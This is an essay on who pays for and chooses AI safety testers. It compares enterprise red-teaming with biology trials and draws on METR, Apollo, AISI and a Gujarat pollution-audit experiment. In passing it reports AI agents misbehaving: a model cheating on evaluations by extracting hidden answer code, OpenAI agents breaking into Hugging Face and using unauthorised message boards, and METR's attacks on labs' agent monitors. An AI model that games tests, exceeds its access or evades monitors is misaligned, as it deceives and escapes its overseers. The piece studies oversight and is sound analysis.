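An enterprise buyer such as the insurer wants to know whether its claims assistant leaks customers' data, obeys hidden instructions, breaks company policy or embarrasses the brand. Many tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four staff over a year, according to a post by one of its authors, published by METR (2026). At 1,800 hours a year each, that is at least 7,200 hours of staff work, not counting the more than 22,000 hours that participants spent in the laboratory.

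| | Enterprise test | Biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 50 to 100 hours | At least 7,200 hours |
| Duration | Two to four weeks | Eight weeks of sessions, over a year in all |
| Cost | $60,000 in the insurer's invented example | $1.9 million |
| Permissions | The system's owner | An ethics board, a biosafety committee and every participant |
| Who benefits most | The buyer | The public, governments and all developers |

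The insurer can also act on its results within days, for instance by stopping the assistant from approving payments. Active Site published its trial in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models.

### Why the insurer wouldn't pay

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the company that could have paid for the test. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses a particular model to cause an outbreak that would cost the world $200 billion. A $2 million test leads the developer to add safeguards that halve this chance. A second test, of a different kind but at the same price, would halve it again. The outbreak would cost the developer $50 billion in lawsuits and lost sales. It would also bankrupt the business whose product the attacker had used, at a cost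 of $1 billion.

| Who decides | Loss from an outbreak | Saved by the first test | Saved by the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| The developer | $50 billion | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| The business | $1 billion | $50,000 | $25,000 |

The savings are averages for one year. Over that period, both tests are worth $2 million to society, only the first is worth it to the developer, and neither is worth it to the business.

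The $50,000 figure also assumes that the attacker will certainly use this business's product. If 1,000 products run on the same model and the attacker is equally likely to pick any of them, the first test saves each business an average of $50. If all 1,000 businesses split the bill, each would pay $2,000, still 40 times what it would gain.

How much society gains from testing depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. At 1 in 100,000, the first test would save society only $1 million a year. But the business has no reason to buy the test even at 1 in 1,000, so better estimates of the risk would probably not lead businesses to buy it.

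A deployer can also do much less than a developer about a bad result. If a test showed that the insurer's rented model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the insurer could block such questions in its own assistant, but an attacker could still use another product built on the same model. Only the developer can retrain the model or change the safeguards for everyone who uses it.

Another obstacle is that few people can do the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that even developers may lack the expertise. An insurer would have more trouble, since it has no biologists to judge a vendor's work and no clearance to read a classified report. METR considers the shortage of talent, especially people who can run a complicated study, a greater barrier to more trials than money.

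A vendor can sell the same prompt-injection tests to thousands of businesses with small changes, while a biology trial has perhaps ten possible customers. If ten developers split the $1.9 million cost, each would pay $190,000. According to METR, most costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is straightforward. But each developer can read the published results without paying, so it has a reason to let the others pay.

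### What vendors and OWASP's lists cover

The products on sale mostly fit this account. OWASP introduces its guide to red-teaming products by naming prompt injection, misuse of models, agents that gain excessive permissions, poisoned data and hallucinations. Misuse could include weapons, but the other risks mainly hurt the company that runs the system or its users. OWASP's 2025 top ten for language-model applications has entries for leaked data, misinformation and runaway computing costs, but none for weapons, which is sensible for a list that helps businesses secure their applications.

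Some commercial tests touch on catastrophic risks. HarmBench, the public set from which Cisco drew its 50 prompts, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons. Mercor has advertised for red teamers who know about biological security, and Gray Swan's paid test of Beam included biological scenarios. The general jailbreak tests that enterprises buy may therefore include a few questions about weapons.

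Refusal tests check whether a model declines harmful requests, which costs much less than finding out whether its answers would help an attacker. A chatbot that gives a confident but wrong answer fails the test, even though the answer may set the attacker back. The grader usually can't tell a helpful answer from a wrong one, because that takes an expert and sometimes a laboratory. Refusal tests therefore can't show that a model is dangerous, but they are still worth running when other evidence shows that it is.

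### Developers, non-profits and governments

Developers do some testing for catastrophic risks themselves. Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a small trial to see whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than another company's model, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, participants did not know which model they were using, but they worked only on paper. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

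Release schedules make more thorough testing difficult. METR points out that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. It proposes separate trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used at each release are still accurate. If a trial found a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model that customers use through its servers. It couldn't do this for an open-weight model like Beam, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

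SecureBio and other specialists provide expertise between trials. SecureBio staff helped develop a virology benchmark. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on its questions in their own specialities. METR estimates that this benchmark cost $400,000 to make and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million, so laboratory trials are not always more expensive than benchmarks. Models also improve until every new one does well on a benchmark, which can then no longer help show that any of them is safe.

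Governments are the obvious buyers of tests that protect everyone. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the science ministry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology.

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to test models' hacking abilities. The network had strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Only that April, AISI had reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The models in the Zero Energy test had their cyber safeguards turned off and faced no active defenders,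 and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore don't mean that a member of the public could do the same with ChatGPT.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage. The expensive part of such a test comes before the first run, and a model can make the test obsolete in days. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand models for much longer.

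Public funding for this work is set to fall. The science ministry gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.30 to the pound, two trials a year like Active Site's would cost roughly £2.9 million, or 5% of the planned annual budget. AISI could probably afford them if it cut something else. It also depends on developers for access. For example, it could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI allowed it.

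### Does the market need help?

Some people would say that the market is already solving the problem. Developers wanted to know how dangerous their models were to computer networks, and firms began selling tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the hardest ones. Irregular had problems with containment, but a few years ago hardly anyone could have bought such a measurement.

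But hacking was an unusually easy place for this market to start. For decades, businesses had paid people to break into their networks, so a trained workforce already existed. A program can check whether a model has reached its target, and repeating a test takes little more than computing time. Biology has no comparable trade in simulated attacks, and its tests need laboratories, safety officers and weeks of human work, however much developers are willing to pay.

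The other objection is that everyday failures deserve most of what enterprises spend. For the insurer this is clearly right. If its assistant has a 5% yearly chance of a data leak costing $2 million, a test that halves the chance saves it $50,000 a year on average, 1,000 times what it would save by helping to prevent the outbreak in the earlier example. Forcing such companies to buy biology tests would waste their money and the time of the few people who can run them. But an argument about how an enterprise should divide its own budget doesn't imply that developers and governments spend enough on the risks that enterprises reasonably ignore.

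The supply of tests varies a great deal from one catastrophic risk to another.

| Risk | Paid supply | Who else tests |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattacks | The best developed, with firms such as Irregular | AISI and developers |
| Loss of control of AI | A few specialists, such as Apollo Research | METR and developers |
| Biological weapons, tested at a computer | Some, including Gray Swan's attack tests | SecureBio, AISI and developers |
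| Biological weapons, tested in a laboratory | Almost none | Active Site, on grants |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Almost none in public view | Mainly governments |

Harmful manipulation of the public falls somewhere in between. Gray Swan tested whether Beam would help with influence operations. But finding out whether the resulting messages change people's minds takes trials with human participants, and academics have run most of those.

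The 2025 trial tested whether AI helps novices, so it also leaves open how much AI helps skilled attackers. A trained team using AI to design something new might be more dangerous. METR warns in its post that a study of experts would be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define and the research needs closer oversight. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* names PhD students as a possible group for later trials and invites funders to get in touch.

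## METR and an Indian audit experiment: does it matter who pays the tester?

METR evaluates frontier models with funding from donors and doesn't charge the developers, which removes one obvious reason to please the company being tested. It is harder to tell whether this makes the results more accurate. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### METR's donors and free model access

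METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals, foundations, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR's *Why donate?* adds that the organisation can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Without this rule, people who own shares in a developer could pay for the evaluation of its models.

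METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million over the six months to August 2026, almost as much as the British government plans to give its own institute in a year. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR needs the money partly to compete with developers for people who can judge the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments. Donors can have preferences too. People who give to an organisation that studies loss of control probably take the danger seriously, and METR might feel some pressure to confirm their fears, though its long list of donors should limit this.

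METR accepts free use of developers' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and describes this support as significant. But it probably depends on developers more for access to unreleased models, which only they can provide. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the British institute's test network was $168 a run. At that rate, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, which METR could afford.

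### What developers control when they don't pay

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a developer can have control over what an evaluator publishes without paying it. OpenAI supplied the model, its unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. According to METR (2026), there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

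The evaluation also left a lot to METR's judgment. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied on the developer's evidence even though it did not take the developer's money.

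METR negotiated better terms for a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. However, each company could redact non-public information about itself. It could also leave the study, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the release of that information. A company with embarrassing results could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part.

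METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that these relationships affected what it wrote. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

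Critics can argue that unpaid evaluators serve the companies they test, which get free expert work and a respected name to cite. METR's record only partly supports this. In 2026 it published new weaknesses it had found in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, after three weeks of attacks on each. The publicity was probably unwelcome to both companies, although they could use the findings to improve their defences.

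The criticism is stronger when it concerns the questions an evaluator agrees not to ask. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices without taking payment from the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they spent six days there. OpenAI had planned two days and twice invited them back to examine more data.

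The agreement covered only what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the adequacy of the planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026). Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI was fairly generous with time and data, but the agreement excluded some of the most awkward questions.

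### What paid evaluators agree to

Apollo Research generally charges a fair market price for its evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also turns down grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules deal with the crudest conflicts of interest, but they can't remove the incentive to keep customers happy so that they come back.

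OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with direct payment or subsidised use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the findings. It argues, with good reason, that the field needs stable funding. Few organisations could raise $71 million from donors, and a rule against payment would leave testing to those that can.

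OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. One excerpt allows an assessor to publish only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's prior written approval. It also treats the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results from model versions that OpenAI has released to the public. A tester can therefore wait for the release, repeat the test and publish, but may be unable to reproduce a result that came from a version without safeguards.

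METR accepted a similar approval condition for GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusing payment did not by itself give it freedom to publish.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consultancy that is paid to help businesses adopt AI.

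OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than that. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

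| Evaluation | Money | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR takes no fee | OpenAI supplies models and internal information | OpenAI must approve |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR takes no fee | Developers supply information and can leave silently | METR decides, after redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo generally charges market rates | Six staff for four months, with access to selected material | Apollo publishes two reports, after redactions |
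| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce decides, after redactions, but can't cover internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI still controls access, but it will find it harder to refuse an important request quietly.

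Apollo has similar rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but also makes it harder to publish a concern that only an employee could have raised.

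Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the offer. A rule about fees would not cover the conflict of interest that arises when a customer might buy its tester, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo.

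Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. That the pilot is voluntary is also a weakness, because OpenAI could decline to renew it if it dislikes the reports.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. At the time of the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year trial of a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

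The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

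Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. If both figures described the same 100 plants, at least 52 of the 59 offenders would have received a false pass. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is a modest drop relative to how widely readings normally vary, and most of it came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new incentives, so individual dishonesty can't fully explain the false passes.

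The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. Auditors in the new system had no customer to please, and they also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. METR has changed only the source of its money. Developers still decide whether to give it access, and nobody routinely repeats its tests on unreleased models. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors without further checks, but weak evidence that donor funding alone would fix the problem.

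### What a second measurement can prove about an AI test

The Gujarat rechecks worked because the amount of pollution a chimney emits doesn't depend on who measures it, so an engineer can take another reading and compare it with the auditor's. The two readings will differ a little, but an auditor who repeatedly reports half the true figure can't plausibly blame measurement error.

The most important omission from an AI tester's report is a weakness the tester didn't find. Suppose a tester reports 12 weaknesses in the insurer's claims assistant and a second tester finds 5 more. The first might have stopped early to save money, avoided a subject the insurer found embarrassing, or worked hard and still missed them. The insurer can't tell which from the second report, and it still doesn't have a true total against which to judge either tester.

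Someone other than the tester can recheck parts of an AI test directly, by rerunning the recorded attacks and regrading a sample of replies to see whether the reported success rate holds. That would expose a tester who invented results or graded too leniently, but not one who chose attacks that were easy for the model to resist.

Planting flaws for testers to find comes closest to the Gujarat method because the person checking knows the right answer. Suppose a careful tester has a 70% chance of finding each planted flaw, and one that stops early has a 20% chance. If an overseer plants ten flaws and investigates every tester that finds three or fewer, it will catch 88% of the early quitters and wrongly suspect about 1% of the careful testers. These probabilities are invented, but the method could give AI testers a similar reason to expect that someone will notice poor work. It is much harder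 to use for dangerous abilities, because nobody can safely plant real expertise in biological weapons for a laboratory to find.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while only a few firms can test a frontier model for scheming. Gujarat's regulator could require an audit, but an AI developer that dislikes a randomly chosen tester can usually refuse the test. The effect on pollution also depended on plants believing the regulator would act on a bad report, so more honest AI tests would have less effect if developers could ignore the results.

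As with the sale of guardrails, the case for separating tester and customer is strongest when outsiders rely on the result. A plant in Gujarat had little use for an accurate pollution reading except to satisfy the regulator, and a false pass cost less than cutting emissions.

### Can reputation keep paid testers honest?

Defenders of the current market can argue that a tester depends on its reputation. Suppose a firm has ten customers that each pay $500,000 a year. If it softens one report to keep an account it would otherwise lose, it gains $500,000 over the next year. If the truth came out and all ten customers left, it would lose $5 million. Honesty is more profitable whenever p × L > G, where p is the chance of exposure, L is the loss from exposure and G is the gain from the softer report. Here, p must exceed 10%.

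That is plausible for jailbreaks. Thousands of people attack a new model as soon as it appears, so a tester who missed an easy attack can look foolish within days. A mistake about whether a model could help with a rare catastrophe is much less likely to be exposed, since years may pass without anyone testing the claim in earnest. A missed weakness also doesn't prove that a tester was lenient, so customers may forgive it.

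The argument from reputation also depends on customers wanting a strict tester. Gujarat's auditors had reputations too, but being known as strict would probably have lost them business, because the plants chose their own auditors. At an AI developer, engineers want to find a flaw before criminals do, while lawyers or sales staff may want a clean report. Reputation should therefore keep testers strict fairly well when engineers commission a private test, and less well when the report is meant to reassure outsiders.

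Irregular's experience suggests that a tester may lose less from a serious failure than the argument assumes. None of the four developers affected by the break-ins seems to have announced that it was replacing Irregular. That case involved an accident rather than a softened report. The developers also had few other firms to turn to, but that shortage protects a lenient tester too.

### Proposals for changing who chooses and pays

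A pooled fund would break the direct link between tester and customer, because developers would pay into it and someone else would choose the testers. In the earlier example of Europe's possible demand, 15 developers needed evaluations worth €60 million a year, or €4 million each if split equally. Charging by revenue or by the computing power used in training might be fairer. A voluntary fund would struggle, because a developer could stay out and still benefit from the public trust that the others had paid for.

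The biology trial already had some features of a pooled fund, since developers contributed through the Frontier Model Forum and no single company hired the researchers. But the forum had a say in decisions about publication, and a fund meant to make testing independent would need to keep its contributors out of those decisions.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester. If one of six qualified firms is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick it every time, while a random draw selects it one time in six. Developers would reasonably object to handing an unreleased model to a firm they consider insecure. But letting a developer reject even one firm without justification would double its chance of getting the lenient one, to one in three, so an independent body would have to judge whether each security objection was genuine. The draw should also include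 only firms with the right expertise, which for some risks may leave two or three.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce. It would be most useful if testers had to state what share of their income came from the tested company, counting free use of its models as income. OpenAI's contract excerpt treats the terms of its agreements as confidential, so OpenAI would have to change that clause or grant exceptions.

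A common format would make such disclosures easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, and METR's *Careers* says METR contributed to it. Disclosure under a standard can show readers which evaluators accepted poor conditions, though it can't make a developer grant access.

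Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors through several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for particular specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American audit firms since the Enron scandal. Reviewing only qualifications and paperwork would leave out what made the Gujarat system credible, so the inspector would also need to repeat some of the auditors' work or plant flaws for them to find.

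### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What it means | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company says | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
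| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels mainly concern access and evidence, so who pays the tester doesn't determine the level. A paid tester with deep access to a company could reach a higher level than a charity that sees only what the company sends it. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but relied heavily on information from those companies. Transluce's pilot offers deeper access to a narrow subject. Neither clearly reaches AAL-2 as the summary defines it.

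The levels should discourage a developer from presenting a two-week attack test as proof that it manages risk well. They could also create a lot of work for the organisations whose staff helped write the proposal, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

Developers describe outside testing more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum says such testing can add "robust methodological independence", but only in "appropriate contexts". The companies' own teams first assess a model's dangerous abilities, then the measures meant to contain them. The developer therefore decides when outside testing is appropriate. Random assignment and pooled funds would partly take that decision away.

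OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, describes independent evaluations as critical and recommends ways to make them valid. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what it thinks assessors should disclose: the system they tested, the tools and software around it, how they drew out its abilities, the resources they had and how they checked the results. Those details would help someone else repeat a test, so they would support rechecking, which was one part of the Gujarat reform. The list doesn't include who chose the tester or how much the tester was paid.

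Governments or testing bodies could also run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI testers. Singapore's sandbox would suit this because many of its applications are ordinary chatbots that several firms could test. Half the deployers could choose their tester as they do now, while the other half received one at random, paid by a central fund. With 20 applications in each group and ten planted flaws in each application, a rise in the share of flaws found from 50% to 65% would be about three times the standard error if every find were independent. Finds by the same tester are not independent, so the trial would have to be larger. A third group, with a central fund but a free choice of tester, would help show whether it matters more who pays the tester or who chooses it.
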